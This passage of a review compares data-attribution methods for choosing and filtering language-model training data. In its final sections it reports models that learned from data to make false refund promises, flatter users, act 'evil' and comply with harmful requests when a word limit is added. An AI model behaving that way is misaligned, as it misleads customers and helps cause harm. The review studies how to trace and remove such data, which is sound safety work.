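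| PIQA (everyday physics) | 77.5 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 79.4 |
| ECQA (common sense) | 69.9 | 69.5 | 71.2 | 71.2 |
| SQuAD (reading) | 75.8 | 76.9 | 76.7 | 79.9 |
| Average | 63.0 | 57.3 | 61.2 | 66.9 |

Plain influence and the pairwise version used the same gradients, so the difference between them comes from the pairwise term. That term improved scores on all seven tests, with GSM8K accounting for half of the average gain. The comparison with LESS is harder to interpret because its AQuA score is well below the 20% expected from guessing among five answers. This suggests a problem with the form of the answers more than with knowledge of algebra. Without AQuA, LESS averages 69.9, slightly above random selection at 69.4, and the pairwise version averages 72.8.

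The step-by-step selection added only about 50 seconds per test, compared with 31 GPU-hours for warm-up training and gradients. But the procedure isn't guaranteed to find the best set, and it depends on the same rough Hessian estimates as other influence methods.

### Rankings that change as the dataset grows

The pairwise term accounts for overlap within the chosen set. An example's value also depends on how much other data the model has. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning*, added single examples to random datasets of k examples and measured how much the test loss fell. Averaged over many datasets, the fall followed a simple law:

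average contribution of z ≈ c(z) / k^α(z)

The number c sets the size of an example's contribution, and α sets how fast that contribution shrinks as the dataset grows. Both vary between examples, so rankings can reverse. Suppose one dialogue has c = 10 and α = 1.5, and another has c = 1 and α = 1. In a dataset of 25 examples, they contribute 0.08 and 0.04. In a dataset of 400, they contribute 0.00125 and 0.0025, so the second dialogue becomes the better choice.

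The law explained at least 92% of the variation in average contributions across three datasets and three types of simple model. In logistic regression, the contribution shrank fastest for examples far from the boundary between the classes. Covert and colleagues suggest that almost any example helps a model find roughly where the boundary is, but after that only nearby examples help refine it.

They also used the law to pick 20 new examples out of 1,000, once for a dataset of 100 and once for a dataset of 1,000. The table shows the average gain in accuracy, in percentage points, on small photographs (CIFAR-10) and film reviews (IMDB).

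| Examples picked for | CIFAR-10, added to 100 | CIFAR-10, added to 1,000 | IMDB, added to 100 | IMDB, added to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dataset of 100 | 3.28 | 0.05 | 2.22 | 0.06 |
| A dataset of 1,000 | 1.99 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Random choice | 2.01 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Selecting examples for the wrong dataset size removed most or all of the advantage over random choice. On a third dataset, from particle physics, both selections did equally well at the larger size, so a tenfold change in size does not always matter. The law also averages over random datasets of a given size, so it would give a refund dialogue the same value whether the developer's existing data contained a thousand refund dialogues or none.

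### Early, middle and late in training

Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, examine how an example's influence depends on when the model trains on it. They ask how the final loss would change if one training step had left the example out and all the other steps had used the same data. For plain gradient descent, they approximate an example's lasting effect on the parameters by working backwards from the end of the run:

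lasting effect of z ≈ η∇L(z) − η Σ (∇L(z′) · ∇L(z)) × lasting effect of z′

The sum includes every later example z′, and each one whose gradient is similar to z's reduces z's effect. An early dialogue about refunds therefore loses most of its influence if hundreds of other refund dialogues follow, but keeps it if only a few do.

Wang and colleagues applied this to Pythia-410M, a small language model, trained on 1% of a large text collection called the Pile. Examples from a brief period at the start, when large gradients were changing the model quickly, strongly influenced the final model. Influence then dropped for a long stretch and rose gradually towards the end, since little training follows the last examples to weaken their effect.

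In another experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 for three passes over Wikipedia text and looked for the examples with the most influence on a training passage about a military video game. After the first pass, a text about the history of war scored higher than the passage itself, which the model had seen during the low-influence stretch of training.

These estimates apply a formula for plain gradient descent to models trained with Adam, which can make them much less accurate. But a separate experiment by Wang and colleagues supports the main pattern. They selected training batches by comparing gradients directly, which does not depend on the formula. Selecting only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as selecting throughout. Selecting only in the first 2,000 steps, less than 4% of the run, gave about half the gain from selecting throughout.

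### When the same data switches from harmful to helpful

One example's influence on another can also change sign during training. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, trained a small network to list the features of plants and animals. It first learned to tell animals from plants, then birds from mammals, and later to make finer distinctions. In the first stage, the dog example helped the network learn about sparrows, because both are animals. In the next stage, it raised the loss on sparrows. Retraining without the dog gave a similar pattern.

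To measure influence at a checkpoint, Lee and colleagues vary the parameters slightly at random and record whether the losses on two examples rise and fall together. Their theory predicts a peak when the model is passing from one way of solving the task to another. If p is the probability of the old solution, the transition adds a term to the covariance of the two losses:

p(1 − p) × (difference in loss on the first example) × (difference in loss on the second)

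Each difference is between the two solutions. The term is largest when p is one half and disappears once the model has settled on one solution, so a score computed afterward can miss the data that mattered most during the transition.

The clearest evidence concerns induction, the ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in a text. After "Ms Okafor" appears in a text, a model with this ability predicts "Okafor" the next time "Ms" appears. Lee and colleagues trained a language model with 3 million parameters several times from the same starting point, on the same data in the same order. In each run they quadrupled the weight of induction examples for a different 500-step period. Extra weight within the first 1,500 steps delayed the ability or prevented it from forming properly. From step 2,000 to 2,500 it made little difference, and after step 4,000 it sped up learning. The parts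 of the model responsible for induction formed as early as step 5,000, compared with about step 7,000 without the extra weight.

These results come from a single run for each period in a tiny model, so the exact steps mean little. Still, the runs differed only in timing, and the same data hindered or helped depending on when it was used. For our developer, a low score for dialogues about disputed invoices may only mean that the assistant is not ready to learn from them yet. TracIn and LESS can hide this because they add up scores from several checkpoints, so an example that hurts early and helps later may end up with a total near zero.

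### Good data wears out

A strict filter leaves less data, so a long training run has to repeat it. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) compared training CLIP on a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs with training it on the best 10% according to a widely used filter. With 128 million training examples, counting repeats, the filtered data led by 7.5 percentage points. Beyond 450 million, the unfiltered pool was better. By then, the model using the filtered data had trained on each pair more than 30 times.

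Goyal and colleagues model this decline with a half-life. The exponent b describes how quickly error falls as training continues, and after k repeats it becomes

b × (½)^(k/τ)

where τ is the number of repeats that halves it. A good example starts with a strong b, but after enough repeats a mediocre example that the model has rarely seen is worth more. The best filter therefore depends on the length of the run. With 32 million training examples, keeping the top 10–20% by another quality score worked best and keeping the top 40% worked worst. With 640 million, the order was reversed.

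In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) found the same reversal in language models. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. The strictest filter kept 2.1% of the sample. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually gave a lower loss on general text than any filtered version. A model with 15 million parameters did better throughout training with most of the filtered versions than with the unfiltered sample.

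When Mohri and colleagues added documents with their words in random order to the training data, the smallest model got worse, so a developer who scored this text with a small model would have discarded it. But the 330-million-parameter model improved after about 11 billion tokens of training, even when the scrambled text was twice the size of the original sample.

Filtering can still be worthwhile despite this result. With a billion-parameter model, training on the unfiltered sample overtook training on data from one common filter after about one pass when the sample had 670 million tokens, but only after about ten passes when it had 10 billion. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for the whole of Common Crawl the crossover would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest existing training runs. They measured loss on ordinary text, and they expect false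 statements to do harm at any scale if a model sees enough of them. Our developer should therefore not keep dialogues that promise the wrong refunds. But if the developer picks the best 500 dialogues and trains for as long as one pass over all 10,000 would take, the assistant will see each one twenty times, and scores for a single pass predict the results of that run poorly.

### When to score the data again

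No study yet offers a general schedule for renewing scores. The evidence does identify changes that should make a developer suspicious of old ones:

- The training set has grown several times larger.
- The model has acquired the skill that the target set measures, or a skill on which it depends.
- Recent training has included many examples similar to the candidates.
- The next run will repeat the selected data many more times than the scores assumed.

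A developer can check whether old scores are out of date by rescoring a few hundred random dialogues with the current model and comparing the new order with the old one. If the two orders disagree, the rest of the ranking is probably out of date too. MATES avoids the need for this check by updating its scores regularly. If there is only enough computation to select data for part of a pretraining run, the results of Wang and colleagues suggest doing so at the beginning and the end.

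Matlin and colleagues propose carrying over to a new run an explanation of why examples helped, instead of the old ranking, which is specific to the run that produced it. Suppose the agent quoted the relevant policy before deciding in all of the best refund dialogues. The developer could look for dialogues with this property in next year's data and train a small model with and without them to see whether the property still helps.

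## Does choosing data by influence beat simpler ways of choosing it?

Our developer could pick 2,000 dialogues without computing gradients. They could draw them at random, or take those that share the most unusual words with the refund requests. They could compare embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to find dialogues with similar content in different words. Or they could use a quality classifier, a small model that rates how good a text is without comparing it to the refund requests. When Xia and colleagues introduced LESS, they reported that it was the only method they tested that helped consistently, and they thought this justified the extra computation. Later comparisons with simple methods have been less favourable.

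### Separating the features from the selection rule

Every method that compares candidates with a target set needs features, the numbers that represent each example, and a rule for turning similarities into a selection. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (2026), Nihal Nayak and colleagues vary the two separately to see which makes the difference. They compare three kinds of features:

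- **Gradient features** are the shortened gradients that LESS computes at four checkpoints.
- **RDS+** averages the activations of the model that the developer plans to train. Later tokens count for more, because the model has read more of the text by then. In a text of three tokens, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6.
- **EMBED** takes its numbers from a small separate model built to represent the meaning of sentences.

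The selection rule matters too. LESS originally scored each candidate by its highest similarity to any target example and kept the top scorers. If one of the fifty refund requests resembles hundreds of dialogues, those dialogues could fill much of the selection. A round-robin rule goes through the requests in turn and selects the most similar dialogue still available for each, so each request gets 40 of the 2,000 places. Nayak and colleagues also test rules from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another with the least effort. These rules spread each target example's weight over many nearby candidates.

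The main experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on 500, 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from Tulu V2, a pool of about 198,000 instructions with answers. The table shows which features gave the best task scores with the round-robin rule.

| Task | Examples in target set | Best features |
|---|---|---|
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 81 | Gradient |
| TyDi QA (questions in nine languages) | 9 | Gradient |
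| MMLU-Pro (advanced questions in many subjects) | 70 | Gradient |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 8 | RDS+ |
| Codex (writing short programs) | 16 | No clear winner; random choice competitive at larger budgets |

The original LESS rule did worse than the other rules on three of the five tasks, even with the same gradient features. Some of the weak results for LESS in other studies may therefore come from its rule rather than its gradients.

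### Lower loss without better answers

To check whether similarity predicts usefulness, Nayak and colleagues put the whole pool in round-robin order, cut it into ten groups from nearest to farthest, and trained a model on 500 examples from each. If the features are informative, the loss on the target set should rise from the nearest group to the farthest. The loss rose this way on all five tasks with gradient features, but the relationship was weak or inconsistent with RDS+ and EMBED, and the farthest group sometimes gave the lowest loss.

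This is a real success for gradients, but it is also what they are designed to do, since the product of two gradients estimates how far the target loss will fall. Task scores were harder to predict. With gradient features, they tended to fall as distance increased on four of the five tasks. But when Nayak and colleagues compared the nearest groups, EMBED's gave better task scores than LESS's on four tasks, even though EMBED's had a much higher target loss.

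One possible reason is that the loss measures how much probability the model gives to the exact wording of the reference answers. A model can solve a problem using different wording, or match the wording closely but get the final number wrong. Text length may also matter. Gradient features favoured shorter texts on every task, and Nayak and colleagues suspect that the longer texts chosen by RDS+ and EMBED help explain why those methods are so competitive at larger budgets.

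They also divided the nearest group into ten smaller ones. Gradient features still predicted which of these would give a lower target loss, but the task scores were all similar. Gradients might therefore help our developer separate relevant dialogues from irrelevant ones, but ranking the most relevant ones precisely would add little.

### Larger budgets, newer models and another pool

Targeted selection helped most when few examples were selected. As the selections grew, random choice caught up on several tasks, and the optimal transport rules overtook the round-robin rule. A plausible reason random choice caught up is that larger samples contain more relevant examples. If 1% of a pool is relevant to the task, 500 random examples include about five relevant ones, but 10,000 include about a hundred, which may be enough to learn from. A targeted method runs out of close matches as the selection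 grows and has to take weaker ones.

Nayak and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the advantage of the subset closest to the target over a random one. Its main term is proportional to B^(−1/d), where B is the budget and d is the number of entries in each feature vector. Gradient features have 8,192 entries, so raising B from 500 to 10,000 would reduce this term by less than 0.04%. The proof also assumes a strongly convex loss. The bound is consistent with random choice catching up as the budget grows, but it does not explain why this happens so quickly.

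Nayak and colleagues repeated the experiments on four newer models: Llama 3.2 3B, SmolLM3 3B, Qwen3 4B and Olmo 3 7B. Gradient similarity predicted the target loss for all of them, and gradient features with the round-robin rule still gave the best scores on most tasks. But for SmolLM3 and Qwen3, which had trained on a lot of text for their size, similarity predicted scores on BBH and Codex less well. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen3 scored higher before fine-tuning than after fine-tuning on any of the selections. They suggest that the pool contained nothing more for it to learn, or that test questions had leaked into its pretraining data. Many earlier studies could not have shown such a result because they don't include the model before fine-tuning as a baseline. Our developer should include the current assistant, without the new training, in any comparison.

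Changing the pool to Dolci Instruct, a newer collection with more synthetic examples of mathematics and programming, made a bigger difference. In a random sample of 200,000 examples from it, gradient similarity again predicted the target loss. But RDS+ and EMBED often equalled or beat gradient features on BBH, Codex and GSM8K, and gradients kept a consistent lead only on TyDi QA. No selection rule was best overall, and random choice was competitive at the larger budgets. Nayak and colleagues attribute the competitiveness of random choice to the quality of the pool. If most of the poor examples have already been removed, a selection method has fewer to avoid.

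### Counting the computation

Scoring a pool by gradients takes about as much computation as training on the whole pool once, because it requires a forward and a backward pass over every example. If a developer keeps 2,000 dialogues from a pool of 10,000, scoring the pool takes about as much computation as five passes of training on the 2,000. LESS repeats the scoring at four checkpoints, which takes about as much computation as training on all 10,000 dialogues four times. Scoring by embeddings needs only the forward pass, and matching words takes almost no computation.

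Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) include this computation in their benchmark, *DATE-LM*. For pretraining, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model from each of two checkpoints for 200 more steps on selected web text, with LAMBADA as the target. All the methods sampled examples from their scores in the same way. The table gives the average accuracy (%) on seven tests and the estimated computation relative to random choice.

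| Method | From step 10,000 | From step 30,000 | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 46.73 | 49.83 | 1× |
| BM25 (shared words, with rare ones counting more) | 47.49 | 50.26 | 1× |
| Embedding similarity | 47.54 | 50.23 | 4.3× |
| Gradient similarity | 47.56 | 50.26 | 11× |
| MATES | 47.76 | 50.13 | 1.13× |
| Classifier for educational value | 47.73 | 50.63 | 1.07× |

The multiples are about what we would expect for a pool ten times the size of the selected data. Computing gradients for the whole pool adds ten times the work of one training pass over the selected data. Computing embeddings adds about a third as much as computing gradients, because it needs only a forward pass, and a backward pass takes about twice the computation of a forward pass.

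Every method beat random choice, but by at most one point, and gradient similarity did no better than matching words. Even these gains may be slightly overstated, because Jiao and colleagues report each method at its best temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. At bad settings, the influence methods could do worse than random choice. The order near the top also differs between sources. DATE-LM's *Data Attribution Methods Leaderboards* add two more tests and list different scores for MATES, which ranks first at step 10,000 in the table above but fourth on the leaderboard.

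The fine-tuning results are worse for gradients. Here the model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and the pool was Tulu 3 before filtering.

| Method | MMLU | GSM8K | BBH | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice, average of three | 60.2 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 1× |
| BM25 | 59.5 | 60.2 | 62.5 | 1× |
| Embedding similarity | 61.2 | 59.2 | 65.9 | 6× |
| RDS+ | 62.4 | 59.6 | 66.9 | 6× |
| Gradient similarity | 58.4 | 57.8 | 65.5 | 11× |
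| LESS | 60.0 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 11× |

LESS scored below the average of the three random selections on all three tests. On MMLU and GSM8K the shortfall is too small to matter, since the random selections themselves differed by a point or more. On BBH, LESS scored lower than every random selection. RDS+ beat all three random selections on two tests, using about half the computation of LESS.

These results seem to contradict the success of gradient features in Nayak and colleagues' main experiments, but two differences in set-up could explain this. Jiao and colleagues took the highest-scoring examples, and they used a newer pool. Nayak and colleagues found that gradient features did less well when they selected examples this way, and also when they used a pool that builds on Tulu 3.

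DATE-LM reports the computation each method uses but doesn't equalise it. In a fully matched comparison, the ten extra units would go towards training the model longer on randomly chosen data. Yin and Rush (2025), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, fitted curves relating performance to total computation. They estimate that for gradient selection to be the best use of a fixed amount of computation, the model being trained must be about ten times as large as the scoring model. For selection by perplexity, which needs only forward passes, the estimated ratio is five.

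This favours scoring with a small proxy model. Nayak and colleagues chose data for Llama-2-7B using gradients from SmolLM-135M, which is about a fiftieth of its size. The selections equalled or beat random choice on all five tasks, and sometimes beat those made with Llama-2-7B's own gradients. But selections made with Pythia-160M did no better than random choice on several tasks. More pretraining did not reliably help either. SmolLM2-135M had seen over three times as much text as SmolLM-135M, but its selections were better on some tasks and worse on others. A developer would therefore have to test a proxy before relying on it.

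### Choosing examples of reasoning

Many developers now fine-tune models on long worked solutions, which take more computation per gradient. In *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning*, Humane, Cudrano and colleagues (2025) used influence to trim LIMO, a small, carefully curated set of mathematics problems with solutions. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the full set and compared its answers to 500 test problems before and after. Some wrong answers had become right, and some right answers had become wrong. They estimated each training example's influence on both groups, removed the 10% that contributed least to the corrections and most to the new errors, and fine-tuned a new model on the rest. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

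| Training data | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of LIMO | 77.2 | 6.9 | 8.1 |
| Random 90% | 78.4 | 8.7 | 10.9 |
| 90% with middling perplexity | 80.5 | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| 90% chosen by RDS+ | 80.2 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| 90% chosen by influence | 81.1 | 8.8 | 11.6 |

Influence came first or joint first on all three benchmarks, but the margins are small. AMC23 has 40 problems and the model tried each one eight times, so influence's lead over random removal is two correct answers out of 320. Each figure comes from a single training run. Removing a random tenth of the data appeared to raise all three scores, which suggests chance could account for much of the difference between the methods.

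Humane and colleagues then used the same selections to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model from another family, and no method was consistently best. They did not count the computation for the influence estimates. Training on mathematics lowered the Llama model's score on GPQA, a test of scientific knowledge, whichever examples the researchers removed. With the influence selection, it fell from 29.7 to 16.5. Qwen's score rose with every selection, from 29.3 to between 31.7 and 33.0.

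In a larger experiment, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026, *DeGMatch*) chose 10,000 of 93,000 long mathematical solutions, using 50 example problems for each target, and trained a model with 7 billion parameters. Averaged over eight tests, random choice scored 55.0, LESS 57.0 and RDS+ 58.2. Simply taking the longest solutions scored 58.7, but these contained twice as many tokens as the LESS selection, so part of their lead may come from training on more text.

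The researchers attribute the weakness of gradient matching to a pattern that most of the gradients share. Just 50 directions accounted for 87% to 89% of the variation among candidate gradients, and these directions were much the same for different targets. Suppose the target gradient is (10, 1) and two candidates have gradients (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarities to the target are 1 and 0.98, so they look almost equally good. If we remove the first coordinate, which all three share, the similarities become 1 and −1.

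DeGMatch does this with real gradients. It first uses embeddings to narrow the pool to three times the number of examples needed, and computes gradients only for those. It then subtracts the average gradient, removes the 50 dominant directions and ranks what remains. It scored 60.7 in the main test, the best of the selection methods. In a smaller experiment that isolated the steps, matching ordinary gradients averaged 44.9, and removing the shared pattern raised the average to 45.9. DeGMatch also came first or joint first on tests of science and programming. On one of three other models, Qwen3-1.7B, RDS+ scored 0.1 points higher.

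The order of the steps is as useful to our developer as the scores, because an embedding filter can discard most of the irrelevant dialogues before the compute-intensive scoring begins. Choosing by length alone would be risky. In programming, training on the longest solutions led to a score of 16.3 on LiveCodeBench, compared with 19.4 for randomly chosen ones.

### Finding bad examples and finding good ones

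Humane and colleagues removed the worst tenth of a dataset, whereas our developer wants the best fifth of one. A method can be good at finding the worst examples and poor at finding the best, or the reverse. In *OpenDataVal*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2023) compared eleven ways of scoring data, using simple classifiers trained on 1,000 examples. They mislabeled up to 20% of the examples and checked how well each method found the mislabeled ones.

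Data-OOB was clearly the best at finding wrong labels. On one dataset, it reached an F1 score of 0.65, compared with 0.53 for the next best method and 0.29 for random guessing. F1 combines the share of wrong labels that a method finds with the share of the examples it flags that are in fact mislabeled. Jiang and colleagues then removed the examples with the highest scores first. Removing the most helpful examples should have made the classifier's accuracy drop quickly, but with Data-OOB it often dropped more slowly than under random removal. AME, which estimates an example's average effect with lasso regression, was no better than chance at finding wrong labels but among the best at finding helpful examples.

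This may be because of how Data-OOB rates examples. It trains many models on random subsets of the data and rates each example by how well the models that weren't trained on it predict its label. A high rating means that the label is probably right, but also that the other data was enough to predict it, so the example may be redundant. In our developer's pool, such an example could be an ordinary refund request that resembles a hundred others.

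### Keeping a property instead of a ranking

Matlin and colleagues accept that methods that need less computation may be enough for many decisions about data. They defend attribution by proposing that developers reuse the property that made examples helpful instead of the ranking. Once developers have used influence scores to discover such a property, a classifier can find it in new data without any gradients. If discovering the property takes as much computation as ten training runs, and the developer uses the classifier in fifty runs, the discovery adds a fifth to the computation of each run.

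The classifier for educational value in DATE-LM shows that a reusable property can be worth having, which is half of this argument. It gave the best result at step 30,000 with only 7% more computation than random choice. But people could guess without any influence scores that educational text would be good for training. Attribution has to find useful properties that nobody would have thought to try, such as the question-and-answer form that led DsDM to choose some odd-looking web pages. Matlin and colleagues expect attribution to be most valuable when a broad category contains both helpful and harmful text whose effects cancel out, or when two explanations of a gain would lead to different selection rules.

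A proposed experiment would test whether choosing data by influence beats simpler methods. Researchers would compute influence on one collection of 10 billion tokens, turn what they learned into a filter, and apply the filter to a separate collection. They would compare it with methods including perplexity, quality classifiers, embedding similarity and changes to the mixture of sources. For each of these alternatives, they could use as much computation for extra training or tuning as attribution used for discovery. They would train at least three models per method, and the filter would have to improve results on new tasks without lowering accuracy on others by more than half a percentage point.

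Matlin and colleagues say that their position fails if criteria derived from attribution do not beat selection by perplexity or by a classifier on new data at equal total computation. This is a strict condition, because it counts all the computation used to find the criteria against a single training run, although a good filter might be reused in many. A failure could mean that the property used as a criterion is wrong or that the influence estimates behind it are inaccurate. To tell these apart, they suggest retraining small models and comparing the actual effects with the estimates.

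## Can influence estimates find the data that would teach unwanted behaviour?

Our developer's assistant has started promising refunds that the company does not give. It probably learned this from some of the old dialogues, and the developer wants to remove or change them before the next training run. The developer can use the same influence formula with a different target set, made up of replies that contain the false promise. A high score now means that giving an example more weight would make such replies more likely.

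### Scoring documents or scoring tokens

In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested whether simply removing the most influential documents would make a model less toxic. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text, scored every document by its influence on a large set of toxic sentences, removed the highest-scoring documents and retrained the model from scratch. Removing up to a tenth of the data reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but perplexity on ordinary text rose by 21% and accuracy on LAMBADA fell by 13%.

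A document's score is the sum of its tokens' scores, so many harmless tokens can offset a few abusive ones. Suppose a dialogue of 1,000 tokens contains ten abusive ones that score 5 each, and the other 990 score −0.05 each. The total is 0.5. A polite dialogue of the same length in which every token scores 0.01 has a total of 10, so the developer would delete the polite one first. Deleting the abusive dialogue would also discard 990 harmless tokens. Toxic sentences also contain commas and words like "the", so documents can score highly for reasons unrelated to toxicity.

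IF-Guide, the method that Coalson and colleagues developed in response, scores each token separately:

token score ≈ −(g_toxic − g_safe)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(token)

Here g_toxic and g_safe are the average gradients of the log-probability of toxic and harmless sentences. Subtracting one from the other cancels much of what the two kinds of sentence have in common. Simply taking the highest-scoring tokens did not work in early trials, so IF-Guide starts with the documents that contain many tokens in the top 1%. It selects those tokens and one neighbour on each side, and stops when it has 2% of all the tokens. Training then minimises

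−Σ log p(ordinary tokens) + λ Σ log p(selected tokens)

With λ = 0, the model reads the selected tokens as context but does not learn to predict them. With λ = 1, training lowers their probability.

The table shows results for Pythia-410M. The model wrote 25 continuations for each prompt, and the Detoxify classifier rated their toxicity from 0 to 1. Two of the comparison methods, direct preference optimization (DPO) and RAD, do not edit the original training data. DPO trains the finished model further on pairs of responses, one marked as preferred, and RAD steers the model away from toxic words as it writes.

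| Method | Highest toxicity, average over prompts | Prompts with a toxic continuation (%) | Perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.57 | 58 | 20.8 | 48 |
| Replacing documents that contain banned words | 0.44 | 42 | 20.6 | 47 |
| Replacing documents that Detoxify rates as toxic | 0.36 | 33 | 20.6 | 46 |
| DPO | 0.41 | 40 | 21.2 | 51 |
| RAD | 0.14 | 12 | – | 48 |
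| IF-Guide, ignoring the selected tokens | 0.30 | 26 | 20.8 | 48 |
| IF-Guide, penalising the selected tokens | 0.14 | 9 | 21.9 | 46 |

Ignoring 2% of the tokens more than halved the share of prompts with a toxic continuation and left perplexity unchanged. Scoring smaller units probably explains much of this success, although IF-Guide also changed the target gradient and the selection rule. Adding the penalty reduced toxicity much further. Across four models, the full method reduced average highest toxicity by a factor of 4.2 to 5.5 and the share of prompts with a toxic continuation by a factor of 6.8 to 10.4.

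These figures somewhat overstate the method's effect, because Detoxify was used both to choose the toxic target sentences and to grade the results. When a different classifier was used to detect implicit toxicity such as stereotyping, the share of prompts that produced a toxic continuation from Pythia-1B fell from 56% to 23%, a factor of 2.4. The method is also sensitive to its settings. 43% of prompts still produced a toxic continuation without the neighbouring tokens, and 45% did with two neighbours on each side. Penalties above λ = 1 made the models repeat words endlessly. Larger models lost more fluency, and the perplexity of Llama-3.2-1B rose from 17.8 to 23.0. Applying the penalty in an extra round of training on a finished model raised perplexity much less, by at most 0.5%.

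Matlin and colleagues also say document removal failed because the unit being scored did not match the source of the harm. They point out that the tests on larger models reused token selections from the same collection of web text, so it remains unclear whether IF-Guide's findings carry over to new text, or whether IF-Guide beats a simple token classifier given the same total computation.

### Using a concept as the target

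False promises about refunds can be worded in many ways, and a target set contains only some of them. The loss on a target reply is the sum of the losses on all its words, so its gradient also reflects words unrelated to the fault. If the bad reply mentions a delivery address, dialogues about delivery addresses may score highly. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which matching words rivalled influence methods at tracing facts to their sources.

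Their method replaces the loss on the target reply with the strength of a concept in the model's activations. Let a be the activations at one layer as the model processes the reply, and let v be a direction that corresponds to the concept. A persona vector, which represents a character trait such as "evil", is one such direction. The strength of the concept is the dot product v · a, and adding an example z with a small weight ε changes it by

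change in concept strength ≈ −ε ∇(v · a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Concept Influence uses the usual influence formula with a different target. Kowal and colleagues applied both versions to a reply that recommended a weapon for revenge and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech laws. They then grouped the training examples by topic. Ordinary influence gave high rankings to topics such as legal terms, tax relief and cooking, whereas Concept Influence gave them to criminality, conspiracy theories and historical oppression.

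The formula still requires gradients and an inverse Hessian, so Kowal and colleagues derive cheaper versions by leaving things out:

1. Without the inverse Hessian and the terms that connect the parameters to the activations, the score depends only on the match between v and the gradient of the training loss with respect to the activations.
2. **Projection difference** replaces this gradient with the difference between two sets of activations, one from the training reply and one from the model's own reply to the same prompt. It measures how far this difference points along v.
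3. **Vector filter** leaves out the model's own reply and measures how far the activations from the training reply point along v. It can give a high score to an example that resembles what the model already writes and would therefore teach it little.

Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 142 with projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. The last two were 8.2 and 20.4 times as fast as Concept Influence, even without counting the time it needs to prepare the inverse Hessian. Both also work on the model before fine-tuning, whereas Kowal and colleagues took the target replies for the gradient methods from the fine-tuned model.

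The scores were tested by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half sound and half flawed. The flawed halves contained extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mistakes in school mathematics. Another language model rated how evil the fine-tuned model's answers were, from 0 to 100. Removing the highest-scoring examples and retraining lowered the rating, and Concept Influence gave the best results on all four datasets. The methods that needed less compute did well when the flawed data resembled the test questions, as with medical advice and opinions. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data, perhaps because mathematical mistakes do not look evil.

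Training on only the highest-scoring 10–20% of examples often produced a more evil model than training on everything. For the insecure code data, Kowal and colleagues report an evil rating of about 1 after training on the full dataset and about 10 after training on a selected subset. Selecting examples is a more informative test here than removing them, because removal can hardly lower a rating of 1. The ranking of methods also depends on the trait. For sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement), projection difference outperformed Concept Influence on the opinions and medical data.

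They then tried the methods on OASST1, a collection of ordinary volunteer-written conversations that includes a small share of toxic text. Fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on the 5% that the vector filter rated safest also gave a score of 67, with an evil rating of 0.8. Training on less data may explain part of the lower rating, since the rating rose with the amount of data. The result is still encouraging for our developer, who could score all the dialogues using only forward passes.

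### Tracing a fault in preference data

Researchers planted the flaws in the datasets used in the main Concept Influence experiments. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) instead traces a fault that appeared by accident in OLMo 2 7B, an open language model. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused to write a message spreading lies about a competitor. After DPO, it still refused the original request but complied 95% of the time when the request also set a 50-word limit. Adding instructions about length or format to other harmful requests had a similar effect.

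The method, which the researchers call a probe, compares two kinds of difference in the activations of the model before DPO:

- **Behaviour difference:** activations for the reply given after DPO, minus activations for the reply given before it. The researchers averaged this over 150 prompts that showed the fault.
- **Example difference:** activations for the preferred response in a training pair, minus activations for the rejected one.

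A training pair scores highly if the difference between its preferred and rejected responses points in the same direction as the behaviour difference. In the highest-scoring pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected response refused. Another language model had used a grading rubric to choose the preferred responses, and it may have rewarded following instructions even when the request was harmful.

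The researchers retrained the model after changing the data and measured how often it gave harmful responses to 120 real requests of this kind. Removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, out of 378,000, reduced the rate by 63%. Swapping the preferred and rejected responses in those pairs reduced it by 78%, but made the model slightly worse at mathematics. Twenty language models had written the responses, and dropping every pair with a response from any of the worst four reduced the rate by 84%. Removing and swapping pairs also made the model slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

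With 30,000 removals, the probe beat both a version of LESS adapted to DPO and a language model that rated each response's toxicity, but it did worse than both with the smallest number of removals. Scoring the dataset cost about $30 in computation with the probe, $320 with LESS and $500 with the language model. These figures leave out the cost of finding the 150 prompts, for which Goodfire generated 8,000 harmful requests, sampled 400 replies to each (3.2 million in all), and had a language model grade every reply. The comparison between LESS and the probe is still fair because LESS used the same prompts, but the toxicity rating did not need them.

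### Changing what an example teaches

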